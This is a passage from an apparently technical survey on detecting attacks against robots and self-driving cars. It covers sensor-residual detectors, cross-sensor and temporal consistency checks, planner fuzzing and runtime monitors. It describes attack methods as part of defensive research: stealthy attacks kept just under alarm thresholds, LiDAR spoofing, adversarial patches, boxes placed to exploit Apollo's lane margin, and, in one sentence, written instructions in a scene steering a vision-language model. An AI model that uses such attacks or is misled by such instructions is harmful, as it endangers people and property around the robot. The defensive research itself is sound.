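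Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, propose a way to compare detectors. They assume an attacker who has taken over a sensor or a motor and knows the model, the test and the threshold. If the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker adapts and stays just below the new one. Every detector has a detection rate of 0% against this attacker, so they compare detectors by how much harm the attacker can do while undetected. They plot the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows a smaller deviation.

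They count false alarms by time because a rate per reading can make frequent alarms seem rare. At ten readings a second, one false alarm per 10,000 readings means one about every 17 minutes. An operator can more easily judge whether an alarm that often is tolerable.

Experiments by Urbina and colleagues on a room-sized water treatment plant show why detection rates alone were not enough to judge a detector. In one stage of the plant, a pump doses acid to keep the water's pH near 7. A simple linear model with a cumulative sum caught every attack the researchers first tried, including one on the pump that a memoryless test missed. But an attacker who knew the detector could bring the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's membranes, in less than three minutes without raising an alarm, even against a more detailed linear model. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than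 five minutes. The attacker could eventually bring the pH below 5 against every model they tested.

To make a water tank overflow, an attacker had to keep the false level 0.3 metres below the real one. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With a memoryless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A cumulative sum prevented the spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. It also performed better on data from an American water utility with more than 100 controllers. In a simulated power grid, the memoryless test did better only with settings that raised false alarms every few seconds. Yet most of the earlier detectors the researchers surveyed used memoryless tests.

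Two of their other findings probably carry over to robots. In the grid simulation, models that included the control commands limited the attacker about ten times better than models that only extrapolated from past readings. This favours predicting a robot's position from its wheel commands over extrapolating from its last few positions. They also found false motor commands harder to hide than false readings. An attacker can choose exactly what a compromised sensor sends to the detector, but has to guess how the physical system will respond to a false command.

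None of these experiments involved a robot, though, and their figures don't transfer to one. A tank takes many minutes to overflow, while the delivery robot can leave the pavement in a few seconds. A drift of 0.3 metres a second may be harmless in an empty field and unacceptable beside traffic, so before choosing b and the threshold, a designer has to decide how far the robot may stray.

### Comparing several sensors with the motion model

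Attackers have a harder task when the robot measures its motion in more than one way. If counterfeit GPS signals shift the delivery robot's reported position sideways, its wheel encoders and laser scanner show no such shift. A majority vote among the sensors can reject the false reading, but if an attacker corrupts two of three sensors so that they agree, the vote identifies the uncorrupted sensor as the faulty one.

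Guo and colleagues designed a detector called RIDS that adds the motion model as a further source of evidence. In the example with two corrupted sensors, the honest reading is the only one that fits the predicted position. The detector works in steps:

1. It collects the commands that the planner sent and the readings from all sensors.
2. It considers several hypotheses about which sensors are sound. Under each one, it uses the supposedly sound sensors as a reference to estimate the robot's state and tests the others against it.
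3. It computes how likely each hypothesis makes the actual readings and keeps the most likely one.
4. It looks at the estimated corruption over a sliding window of recent readings and raises an alarm if enough of them are suspicious.

The result includes which sensor the attacker corrupted and by how much. The same calculation also works for attacks on the motors. If all the sensors agree with one another but not with the prediction, the robot has probably not carried out its command, for example because malware changed the command before it reached the wheels.

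Guo and colleagues tested RIDS on a Khepera, a small wheeled laboratory robot, with three sensors. The attacks included signal interference, false sensor signals, physical damage and a logic bomb, which is malicious code that waits for a set condition before it acts. Over 20 experiments, the average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1%, and the average detection delay for each attack was at most 0.40 seconds. These are good results on a real robot, but a motion model is less accurate on wet pavement than on a laboratory floor. A wheel that slips on leaves fails to carry out its command, just as it might during an attack on the motor, and the residuals alone may not distinguish the two.

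RIDS assumes that at least one sensor is sound and that the planner, in which the detector runs, is trustworthy. Guo and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that different sensors need different exploits and that an attacker would have to launch them all at once. This is convincing for an attacker with a radio transmitter or a loudspeaker, but less so for an intruder with root access to the robot's main computer, such as Laflamme gained on the Unitree G1, if all the readings pass through that computer. Urbina and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an attacker who controls every sensor and motor can report exactly the motion that the model expects while driving the system somewhere else. The residuals then stay at zero, apart from noise.

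*RoboADS* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018), by the same six researchers a year later, extends the approach to sensor and motor faults as well as attacks. They tested the new detector on two types of mobile robot with different motion models, against signal interference, false sensor signals, a logic bomb and physical jamming, and they report effective detection with small delays. A companion report, *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (2018), derives an algorithm that uses the sensor readings and planned commands to estimate the robot's state and the size of the corruption together. Treating attacks and faults alike is sensible for detection, since a jammed wheel is dangerous whatever the cause, but it leaves open whether an attacker caused the alarm.

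### Control invariants on drones and rovers

Choi and colleagues put the vehicle's controller inside the model. Their input is the target, such as a roll angle of 10 degrees, and the model predicts how the vehicle and its controller will respond together:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the target, x is the current internal state of the vehicle and controller, x′ is the next state, and y is the predicted value of a measured output, such as the roll angle. The four matrices A, B, C and D differ from vehicle to vehicle. Choi and colleagues call the resulting equations control invariants. All four-rotor drones share the same equation template, so the researchers only had to fit the coefficients to recordings of normal missions. For one drone, the error stopped falling after about five flights. They then inserted the check into the compiled control program, so they didn't need the manufacturer's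 source code. The check slowed the program by less than 2.3%.

The alarm rule averages the squared error over a time window. On an IRIS+ drone, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91. Choi and colleagues give this threshold in degrees, but their algorithm squares the error, so a steady error of roughly 9.5 degrees would reach it. They based the threshold on the largest error in the normal missions. When a window ends without an alarm, the monitor resets the error to zero and restarts its prediction from the measured state. This prevents harmless modelling errors from accumulating, but it also discards the evidence of a slow attack. If the measured state is already false, the next prediction starts from the false value.

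The evaluation covered ten vehicles in eleven configurations. Three drones and a rover were real, and the other six vehicles were simulated. The researchers lacked equipment such as sound emitters, so they altered sensor readings, motor signals or control settings by adding code to the control programs. The experiments therefore test whether the detector recognises false values, but not whether an outsider could produce them with a loudspeaker or transmitter. Five of the tests on real vehicles had a delay.

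| Vehicle | Attack | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ drone | False readings of the roll angle | 0.1 s |
| IRIS+ drone | A constant value in place of one motor's signal | 0.1 s |
| IRIS+ drone | A control setting changed by a factor of six | 1.1 s |
| Erle-Rover | False steering signal | 0.1 s |
| Erle-Rover | False GPS position | 0.6 s |

The changed control setting took longest to detect because its effect on the drone's motion built up gradually. In the first two tests, the alarms came quickly but the drone still crashed, because the experiment covered only detection, not recovery.

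Each vehicle also flew or drove 20 normal missions without a false alarm, and the detector caught every attack in another 20, after 0.2 seconds on average. Because 20 missions is a small sample, the true false-alarm rate for any single vehicle could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, and so could the rate of missed attacks. The error of a drone in a sharp turn stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres per second, which is storm force, and rose markedly only at 30.

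How well the method resists a careful attacker is less clear. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its control settings or its planned manoeuvres. Urbina and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In a sixth test, an attacker who did not know the rover's route set its heading sensor to +30, 0 and −30 degrees at different times, and the errors were large enough to detect. But those were sudden jumps, which any residual test should handle well. Choi and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out an attacker who imitates the vehicle closely, though they expect this to be hard to do through indirect physical means. They suggest, but did not test, having the vehicle switch regularly to secret control settings and make a few test manoeuvres, which an attacker could not predict.

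Later work supports the more pessimistic assumption. Dash, Karimibuiki and Pattabiraman (2020) devised three kinds of stealthy attack that evaded detectors relying on control models and disrupted the vehicles' missions. Giraldo and Cárdenas, who worked on the water-plant experiments, helped to develop another detector for vehicles, described in *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020). The team implemented it on two popular open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles and reported that it was effective.

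A detector that catches most crude attacks may still miss a patient attacker. A more useful measure for an owner choosing among these detectors would be how many metres an informed attacker can move the vehicle before the alarm sounds, with false alarms limited to, say, one per ten hours of driving.

### Correct readings with a deceptive meaning

A residual can expose a false reading, but the scanner measures the cardboard boxes correctly. Suppose it measures them 10.0 metres ahead. The robot drives 0.1 metres towards them, the model predicts 9.9 metres for the next scan, and the scanner measures 9.9 metres, so the residual is zero. When the robot turns into the side street, the gyroscope measures the turn that the controller commanded, so that residual is also zero. The first scan that includes the boxes does differ from the previous one, but so would the first scan that includes a parked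 van. These detectors predict the robot's own motion and cannot predict what people will put in the street.

The printed picture of a fire extinguisher also passes the physics check, because it fools the object detector while the patrol robot still moves as predicted. Choi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on a vehicle's computer vision. A monitor has to check the recognised object itself to catch the printout.

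This method also misses a hijacked planner. The motion model takes the command u as given, so the residuals show only whether the robot carried it out. If the thieves take over the planner and send the robot to the alley at walking pace, the robot moves as commanded, the sensor readings match, and every residual is small. Guo and colleagues therefore have to assume that the planner is trustworthy.

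Checking readings against the robot's motion exposes some false obstacles but not others. Suppose a laser makes the scanner measure a false obstacle 0.8 metres ahead. If the robot moves forward 0.1 metres and the measured distance remains 0.8 metres, a model that assumes a stationary obstacle predicts 0.7 metres, which leaves a residual of 0.1 metres. But a pedestrian walking ahead at the robot's speed produces the same readings. To avoid an alarm for every pedestrian, the designer has to use a model that allows obstacles to move, and a false obstacle that moves plausibly then passes the check.

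## Checking perceived objects across sensors, time and context

A consistency check tests whether two or more sources of information about the same thing agree. A monitor can use one to find out whether the fire extinguisher that the patrol robot has recognised is real. It might compare the camera image with data from another sensor, the object's movement over the last second or a map of the building.

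### How attackers hide, invent and mislabel objects

An object detector gives each region of an image a score for every class it knows, such as "person" or "stop sign". It usually reports the class with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. An attacker can change these scores without touching the camera, for instance by sticking a printed pattern on the object. Attackers who know the detector can compute such a pattern, called an adversarial patch, by altering it in small steps and keeping the changes that move the scores in the direction they want. The printed extinguisher needs no computation because an ordinary photograph already contains the features that the detector associates with the label.

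In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of attack. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and a real extinguisher scores 0.9. A hiding attack might lower that score to 0.3, so the robot records only background. An appearing attack raises the score of a bare piece of wall above 0.5, so the robot records an object that isn't there. In a miscategorisation attack, the wrong class gets the highest score, as when Tesla's camera system misread the altered speed-limit sign.

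Detectors that work on laser scans have similar weaknesses. In an attack by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a device at the roadside fires laser pulses so that a car's scanner measures points where nothing stands. A real car a few metres ahead produces about 2,000 points. Yet with only 60 false points, each of three detectors reported a car in more than 80% of attempts. The detectors had learned that a car partly hidden behind another one produces few points, and they accepted equally few points from a car with nothing in front of it. (For most of the tests, Sun and colleagues inserted the points into recorded scans by computer.)

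Such an attack leaves much of the monitor's information unchanged, including the raw measurements, earlier frames, neighbouring objects and perhaps a map. A check's success depends on whether it uses information that the attacker could not also alter.

### Agreement between sensors

A check between a camera and a laser scanner compares the objects that the camera's detector recognised with the obstacles in the laser scan. It pairs detections in the same place, checks whether their distance and size agree, and lists the objects that only one sensor supports. For instance, a person in the image with no laser points at that spot may be a projection on the road, while laser points with no matching camera label may come from an object hidden by an adversarial patch.

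Few other checks can expose a hidden object, because most start from an object the detector has reported. But sensors can also disagree when there is no attack. Laser light may pass through a glass door that the camera's detector recognises, and a pillar may have no label because the detector was not trained to recognise pillars. If the designer treats every unlabelled obstacle as an attack, ordinary furniture will cause false alarms.

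A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) addresses this with a diagnostic graph, which organises the results of many tests by the parts of the perception system they concern. A simple system in the paper has one list of obstacles from the laser scanner, another from the camera and a third that combines the two. Suppose the camera's list disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other. One of the paper's algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results, and here a fault in the camera's detector is enough. Other versions compute probabilities or use a neural network trained to predict failures from the graph.

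Antonante and colleagues tested the monitors on Baidu's self-driving software in a simulator. The monitors typically took less than 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. The researchers count a neural network's wrong answer as a fault even when the network runs correctly, so the method should also apply to adversarial patches. However, the experiments recreated failures and did not include an attacker who plans around the monitor. Like a majority vote, the search for the smallest set of faults identifies the wrong sensor as faulty if an attacker fools two of three sensors in the same way. The fused list adds less evidence than it seems to, because the software computes it from the other two lists.

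Raw laser points can expose an invented object even without a second sensor. Sun and colleagues built a detector called CARLO on the fact that a solid car stops most of the laser pulses that reach it. If the car is fake, most pulses continue through the space it supposedly occupies and hit something behind it. CARLO takes the box that the object detector has drawn around the car and computes

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the direction of the box)

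Suppose 2,000 pulses go in that direction. If a real car stops 1,900 of them, g is 100 / 2,000, or 0.05. If the attacker has replaced 60 of them with false points and the rest pass through, g is 1,940 / 2,000, or 0.97. Points on the ground make some cases ambiguous, and for these CARLO runs a slower test. It divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and computes the share of cells that laser pulses have crossed without hitting anything. The fast test takes about 5 milliseconds and the slow one about 100, but CARLO rarely needs the slow one, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

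CARLO reduced the attack's mean success rate to 5.5%. It also withstood an adapted attack in which the attacker tried to shrink the box so that less of it would be empty. At least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were fake, and the real ones among them were all cars at least 40 metres away. That percentage depends on how common fakes are. Sun and colleagues put fake cars into every scan, but fakes are rare in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false. CARLO examines only objects that the detector reports, so it can't find hidden ones.

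### The printed fire extinguisher

When Colledanchise submitted the image of the printout to Google's image-recognition service, the labels returned included "fire extinguisher" and "cylinder", the latter with a score of 80%, although the printout was a flat piece of paper. A depth sensor, which measures the distance to each point in its view, can test whether the object is really a cylinder.

Suppose the patrol robot stops with its depth sensor 2 metres from the object. A real extinguisher with a diameter of 15 centimetres has a radius r of 7.5 centimetres. At a sideways distance x from its middle, the surface is further from the sensor than the nearest point by about

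d(x) = r − √(r² − x²)

| Sideways distance from the middle | Extra distance, printed sheet | Extra distance, real cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 cm | 0 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 6 cm | 0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 7 cm | 0 cm | 4.8 cm |

The monitor takes the camera's label and the depth readings inside the object's bounding box. It fits both a flat surface and a cylinder to the readings and compares the errors. The flat surface has to be allowed to tilt, because a sheet seen at an angle gets steadily further away towards one side, whereas a cylinder curves away on both sides. The monitor should report whether the depth readings confirm the label, contradict it or are too inaccurate to decide.

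The last result will be common at a distance. The error of a stereo depth camera grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error of 1 centimetre at 2 metres becomes 25 centimetres at 10 metres, which hides the curve. At 4 metres, the 4-centimetre error is too large to measure the curve from a few readings, but the monitor can still detect whether the object stands out 15 centimetres from the wall or hangs flat against it.

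A map would do little against this attack and could even help the arsonist, because the printout hangs where the map places an extinguisher and so the false label matches the map. Checking whether the object moves doesn't help either, since a real extinguisher also stays still.

An arsonist who knows about the depth sensor can hang up an empty cylinder instead. It has the right colour, curve and position, and it stands out from the wall, so it passes every test described so far. The tests correctly identify a red cylinder, but the robot's task was to make sure that people could put out a fire. That depends on the cylinder's contents, which neither the camera nor the depth sensor measures.

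Further evidence would have to come from the extinguisher's contents. A scale in the wall bracket could expose an empty shell, but not one filled with sand. The robot could photograph the pressure gauge, but an arsonist can print a false dial as easily as a false extinguisher. A pressure sensor that reports over an authenticated connection would be harder to fake, though its owner would have to protect both the sensor and the connection. The monitor could also use the extinguisher's history. If door records and earlier images suggest that somebody took it down overnight, the monitor could ask a person to inspect it, which may be the cheapest reliable test.

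### Agreement over time

An object's movement provides evidence that a single image does not. A detector can track the object's position and size across successive frames and raise an alarm if it appears, moves or disappears in a way that a real object of its class would not.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies this to laser scans. Its prototype, 3D-TC2, predicts which objects should be present and compares them with those the detector reports. A car that suddenly appears 6 metres ahead on an open road fails the test. The prototype detected fake cars with a reported success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and it ran 41 times a second. The paper leaves smaller objects, and attackers who maintain the fake car over many scans, for future work.

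A monitor can also ask whether the movement fits the label. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, developed a detector called PercepGuard that works in three steps:

1. The robot's object detector and tracker give each object a label and a sequence of boxes, each described by its position, height and width in the image.
2. A recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary with every new box, predicts the label from the boxes alone.
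3. After a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if the two labels differ.

Suppose a screen on the back of a car shows a patch that makes the detector label the car as a person. The bounding box is still wider than a person's and stays in the middle of the view at 40 miles per hour, so the network predicts a car.

PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5% of attack-free objects in real driving videos and on 8% in simulated ones. At the lower rate, a robot that tracks 20 objects a minute would get about one false alarm a minute. The driving videos had five frames a second, so the five frames used in the experiment covered about a second of movement. Man and colleagues say that five frames are enough, which at 30 frames a second means a decision in 0.17 seconds, but a camera that records faster than those videos may need more frames to capture as much movement.

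With real driving videos, PercepGuard caught more than 99% of simulated patch attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. An adaptive attacker, who designs the patch to change the boxes as well as the label, reduced this to 86% with the largest patch. In a simulated dataset that also provided the robot car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, PercepGuard caught 99% of these adaptive attacks. The team then drove behind a vehicle and changed that vehicle's appearance with a monitor or a projector. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

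Later tests of PercepGuard by other researchers were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. *FlyTrap* (2025) studies physical attacks on camera systems that follow a moving target. Against its adaptive attack, PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 2.8%, lower than the rate at which it had flagged harmless objects in the original experiments. That test used a different kind of tracking system and only the boxes, without the speed information that had helped before. Even so, the result is a good reason not to expect the 99% to hold against a new attack.

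Some of PercepGuard's developers later built *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) to make the evidence harder to imitate. It checks an object's label against the object's estimated parts. An object labelled as a person, for example, should have limbs in a human arrangement. Adaptive attacks on this system needed perturbations 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on object tracking, which makes them less practical, although an attacker with a big enough screen might still be able to carry them out.

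### Agreement with context

A wrong label often doesn't fit an object's surroundings. Stop signs, for example, tend to appear near junctions, along with stop lines and pedestrian crossings. If a detector reports a speed-limit sign in such a scene, the surroundings are evidence against the label.

Li and colleagues turned this into a test based on the usual surroundings of each object class. For each class, they used attack-free images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is a region's own features together with its relations to other regions of the same object, other objects, the background and the whole scene. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar combinations of these much more accurately than unfamiliar ones. When the detector reports a speed-limit sign, the monitor uses the autoencoder for speed-limit signs and raises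 an alarm if the reconstruction error is large.

Li and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 images of stop signs that they had altered so that the detector misread them. The check caught 54% of the altered signs with false alarms on 0.1% of attack-free regions, 74% with false alarms on 1%, and 89% with false alarms on 5%. An older method that does not use context caught none at the 1% rate and only 3% at the 5% rate. However, an image contains many regions. If it has 100 and their errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per region produces a false alarm in almost one image in ten. They also added the stickers to the images digitally, so the results do not reflect the difficulties of a real attack.

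The check can flag the wrong object. In one example from Li and colleagues, an attack made the detector misread a horse, and the check then flagged the person near it because that person's surroundings no longer seemed right. They say this was rare. A more basic weakness is that the check examines one image at a time. As Man and colleagues point out, a person detected in the middle of the view could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car, or a car driving ahead that has been misread. Attackers can also adapt the context. Man and colleagues cite a later attack designed to evade context checks, by a team that included several of the researchers who developed the original check.

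In a known building, the operator can take a simpler approach and give the robot a list of the extinguishers, doors and machines that should be there, with their positions. The monitor compares this list with the recognised objects and reports anything missing or unexpected. This could reveal a hidden extinguisher, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a cleaner moved one, and it would miss any attack that keeps the recognised objects consistent with the list.

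A monitor can also combine several kinds of evidence. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, uses different forms of consistency reasoning to detect mislabelled objects and is intended to be fast enough for real-time use. A vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images in words, could also provide context. The monitor could send it the image and use it to check whether the extinguisher is real or a picture, and whether it fits the room. Such a model can handle many more kinds of scene than a set of autoencoders can. But it receives the same camera image as the object detector, so a good photograph may mislead both, and an attacker could try to influence its answer with written instructions in the scene. Large models are also slow compared with a check that takes a few milliseconds, so they suit inspections, where the robot can wait for an answer, better than braking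 decisions. The operator would still have to measure false alarms on ordinary images from the same building.

None of these checks helps much against the cardboard boxes that force the delivery robot into the alley. The camera and the laser scanner both detect the boxes, the boxes stay where they are, and a few boxes outside a row of shops are not unusual.

### When one object misleads several sensors

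These checks may miss some attacks because different sensors measure the same physical object. A change to its shape affects both the camera image and the laser points, so one well-designed object might fool both detectors, leaving the monitor no disagreement to detect. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues described such physical attacks on self-driving systems that combine the two sensors. The empty cylinder has much the same effect and requires no computation.

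The objection is right that two sensors don't automatically give twice the protection. How much a second one adds depends on how independent it is. The chance that an attack fools both is

P(both) = P(camera) × P(depth sensor, given that it fools the camera)

If 20% of attacks fool each sensor and the two sensors' failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks fool both. If every attack that fools the camera also fools the depth sensor, 20% fool both, and the second sensor adds no protection. An attacker brings the rate closer to 20% by designing an object that fools both sensors, as the cylinder does, instead of using a printout, which fools only the camera.

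PercepGuard's simulated tests with speed information show the effect of independence. The attacker knew the defence and could falsify data from one or more sensors.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks that PercepGuard caught |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and laser scanner | 97.9% |
| Camera and the car's own speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Controlling the laser scanner helped the attacker only slightly, because the scanner supplied the object's relative speed, which the network could already estimate from how the box grew or shrank in the camera image. The speed sensor mattered more because it provided information that the image did not. It is also difficult to attack from outside, since the attacker's device has to be within a few centimetres of it. Man and colleagues acknowledge that with all three sensors compromised, PercepGuard did worse than the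 basic version did without any speed data. Adding a data source can therefore make detection worse if the monitor relies on it and the attacker controls it.

The number of sources also limits how many faulty ones a monitor can identify. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) adapts a method from multiprocessor computers to calculate this limit for a given set of mutual tests. Designers who use this method must be careful about what they count as a separate source. For example, an object detector and a vision-language model that share one camera can both fail because of the same picture.

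Another robot with a different view of the object is a more independent source, but it can be hacked. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) studies attacks on vehicles that share what they perceive. The attacker's information agrees with everything the receiving vehicle can check and is false only in areas that this vehicle cannot verify for itself. The proposed defence, STTrust, still compares the vehicles' information within each frame, but also considers whether objects move consistently from frame to frame and how trustworthy each sender has been. A fleet of hospital robots that warn one another about obstacles would face the same problem.

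Evidence on coordinated attacks is thin. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid robot security and found that researchers typically test perception defences against one type of attack at a time. Practitioners nevertheless recommend cross-checks. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues that no sensor should determine a physical action on its own. This advice is sensible for objects like the extinguisher, but it is a vendor's opinion without test results to support it.

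### From cars to indoor robots

Most of these numbers come from road traffic. CARLO's experiments covered only cars, because detectors at the time were not good enough at recognising pedestrians and cyclists in laser scans. PercepGuard was trained on dashboard videos and simulated streets, and Antonante and colleagues used a driving simulator. Li and colleagues used general photographs, which include some indoor objects, but their most detailed test was on stop signs.

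The geometry behind CARLO also applies indoors, since solid objects still block laser pulses, but its settings do not suit indoor objects. An extinguisher 15 centimetres across is narrower than one of CARLO's 25-centimetre cells, so the slower test would be too coarse for it. Many indoor objects, such as chairs and wire shelves, also let a large share of the pulses through, so a threshold chosen for cars could make them look fake. Some indoor robots have a laser scanner that measures only one horizontal slice of the room, which gives much less data for checking an object's shape.

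Checks on movement probably lose the most effectiveness indoors. PercepGuard benefits from the difference between a car's speed and a person's, but in a corridor, people, trolleys and robots all move at walking pace. The two attacks it missed on the road took place at 2 miles per hour (0.9 metres per second), about as fast as the delivery robot drives. Many objects that matter indoors, including extinguishers and doors, don't travel.

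A detector trained in one place may also raise more false alarms in another. When Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on real streets, it flagged 17% of attack-free objects after training on simulated streets, compared with 5% after training on real ones. A hospital ward differs from a real street far more than a simulated street does. Context checks also need a lot of data. Li and colleagues trained autoencoders for only 11 of the 80 object classes in the larger of their two datasets, so that each had enough examples.

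The operator of an indoor robot usually knows the building, can list what should be in it and can let the robot drive up to a suspicious object for a closer look, which a car on a motorway can't do. For the patrol robot, an inventory and a depth measurement from 2 metres are probably more useful than a detector that learned how cars move. Its operator could test this fairly easily by hanging printouts of extinguishers among the real ones and counting the missed fakes and the false alarms.

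## Monitoring whether plans and tasks unfold as expected

A robot can perceive every object correctly and still make a bad decision, because its planner follows rules about how to react to those objects. An attacker who knows one of these rules can arrange real objects so that the rule produces the wrong result. Checking perception would not reveal the attack because the objects are real, so a monitor has to examine the decision or the progress of the task.

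### Roadside objects that stop a self-driving car

Some of the best evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied behavioural planning, the stage at which a car decides whether to keep driving, stop or change lanes. They looked for harmless objects that make a planner give up a manoeuvre it could safely carry out. In this attack, which they call semantic denial of service, the program runs normally but the car stops or fails to reach its destination. The attacker can't tamper with the software or sensors and can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car.

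One of the flaws they found is in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. When version 5.0 works out whether a lane is clear, it keeps a distance of 0.4 metres from every obstacle at the side. A narrow urban lane is 2.7 metres wide. If a box stands just outside the lane on each side, the space left for the car is

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the lane as blocked although nothing is in it. On a single-lane road, the car stops and never moves on. By the same calculation, each box can be up to 10 centimetres outside the lane. One box can also be up to 5 metres further along the road than the other.

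To find such flaws automatically, Wan and colleagues built a testing tool called PlanFuzz. A tester first writes planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, limits where added objects may be, and states what the planner should still do. For example, a car that is following its lane should keep driving if all stationary objects are outside the lane. PlanFuzz then searches for a counterexample:

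1. It takes a moment from a simulated drive and adds objects at random.
2. It moves any object that breaks the limits to the nearest permitted place, so a box in the lane ends up beside it.
3. It gives the planner the true position and size of every object, which rules out perception errors as the cause of a bad decision.
4. It measures how close the planner's code came to the unwanted decision. If two boxes leave 2.3 metres for a car that needs 2.11, the planner is 0.19 metres away from treating the lane as blocked.
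5. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies and recombines them, and repeats the process until the planner breaks the invariant or the search stops improving.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware, another open-source driving system. Eight can keep a car from reaching its destination, and the ninth causes an emergency stop. Only one flaw looks like a programming error, and the others come from overcautious settings or logic. PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the measurement in step 4. A conventional testing tool that varies a program's inputs at random found none of the nine in 24 hours.

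In one simulated attack, two parked bicycles kept an Apollo car waiting indefinitely at an empty four-way stop. The planner counted bicycles up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane as traffic waiting its turn, and two were enough to defeat all of Apollo's timeouts for such situations. For a test with real sensor data, the researchers manually drove a car towards a cardboard box and a rubbish bin on either side of a marked lane, then ran Autoware's detection and planning on the recordings. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop. Because a person was driving, the test confirms the planner's decision but not the complete attack.

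These planners follow programmed rules, as most industrial ones did in 2022. Researchers have since studied learned planners too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that use a planning model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input alter the output. It also describes a method that generates natural-looking traffic scenes to test planners. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports only a few studies of physical attacks on planning itself, and its own attack starts with a perception error that spreads into the car's prediction of how other vehicles will move.

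The Apollo flaw also suggests that the alley theft needs fewer boxes than it first seemed. Suppose the delivery robot is 0.6 metres wide and its planner keeps 0.3 metres free on each side, so it needs a gap of 1.2 metres. If the thieves leave a gap of 1.1 metres on a pavement 2 metres wide, the robot will turn round, but pedestrians will walk through without noticing anything odd.

A smaller safety margin would make this harder but could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks at low speed, and they leave detecting suspicious object placements to future work. Developers run PlanFuzz on the planner's source code before release. They could reuse its invariants in a running car, for instance to raise an alarm when the car has stopped although every object is outside its lane. The alarm would not go off if boxes actually blocked the street, because a detour is then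 the correct decision.

### Colledanchise's proposals for detection

To detect behaviour-level attacks, Colledanchise proposes three kinds of monitor in his preprint.

A quality-of-service monitor measures how well the robot performs, for example how long its deliveries take or how much energy they use. It relies on the expectation that an attack will worsen at least one of these measures. The monitor needs no description of the attack, but heavy rain or a worn battery could also trigger it.

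A runtime monitor watches a running robot and reports when it violates a stated property. Colledanchise suggests deriving such monitors from formal specifications. In his example, the monitor starts a timer when the robot gets a new destination and raises an alarm if the robot has not arrived within time T. He says this could detect the theft with the moved boxes.

Learned anomaly detectors train on recordings of tasks that people have labelled as normal or failed. Colledanchise notes that detectors trained without labels perform very poorly compared with these. The need for labelled recordings makes this kind of attack hard to detect, because hardly anyone will have recordings of thieves steering a robot into an alley. He also warns that a robot can behave unusually without failing, and that false alarms reduce people's trust in it.

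Colledanchise developed the second proposal further with other researchers, for robots that use behaviour trees.

### From a written requirement to a running monitor

In *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) built monitors for a service robot that drives to a destination. If its battery falls below 30%, the robot must go to a charging station, recharge fully and then continue to its destination.

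The robot's software has three levels. The behaviour tree selects what the robot does next. Each condition or action in the tree calls a skill, a small program for one step, such as checking the battery or driving to the charging station. The skills exchange messages with components, which provide functions like navigation and battery readings. When the tree evaluates the condition "battery level above 30%", the corresponding skill sends a request to the battery reader, which replies with "ok" and the current level. When the tree selects the recharge action, another skill sends the navigation component a command to start driving to the charging station.

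The monitors use these messages as evidence. The researchers express each requirement in SCOPE, a small language based on a timed logic, which is a formal notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Slightly simplified, their two battery rules are:

always (the battery reply is valid **implies** level ≥ 20%)

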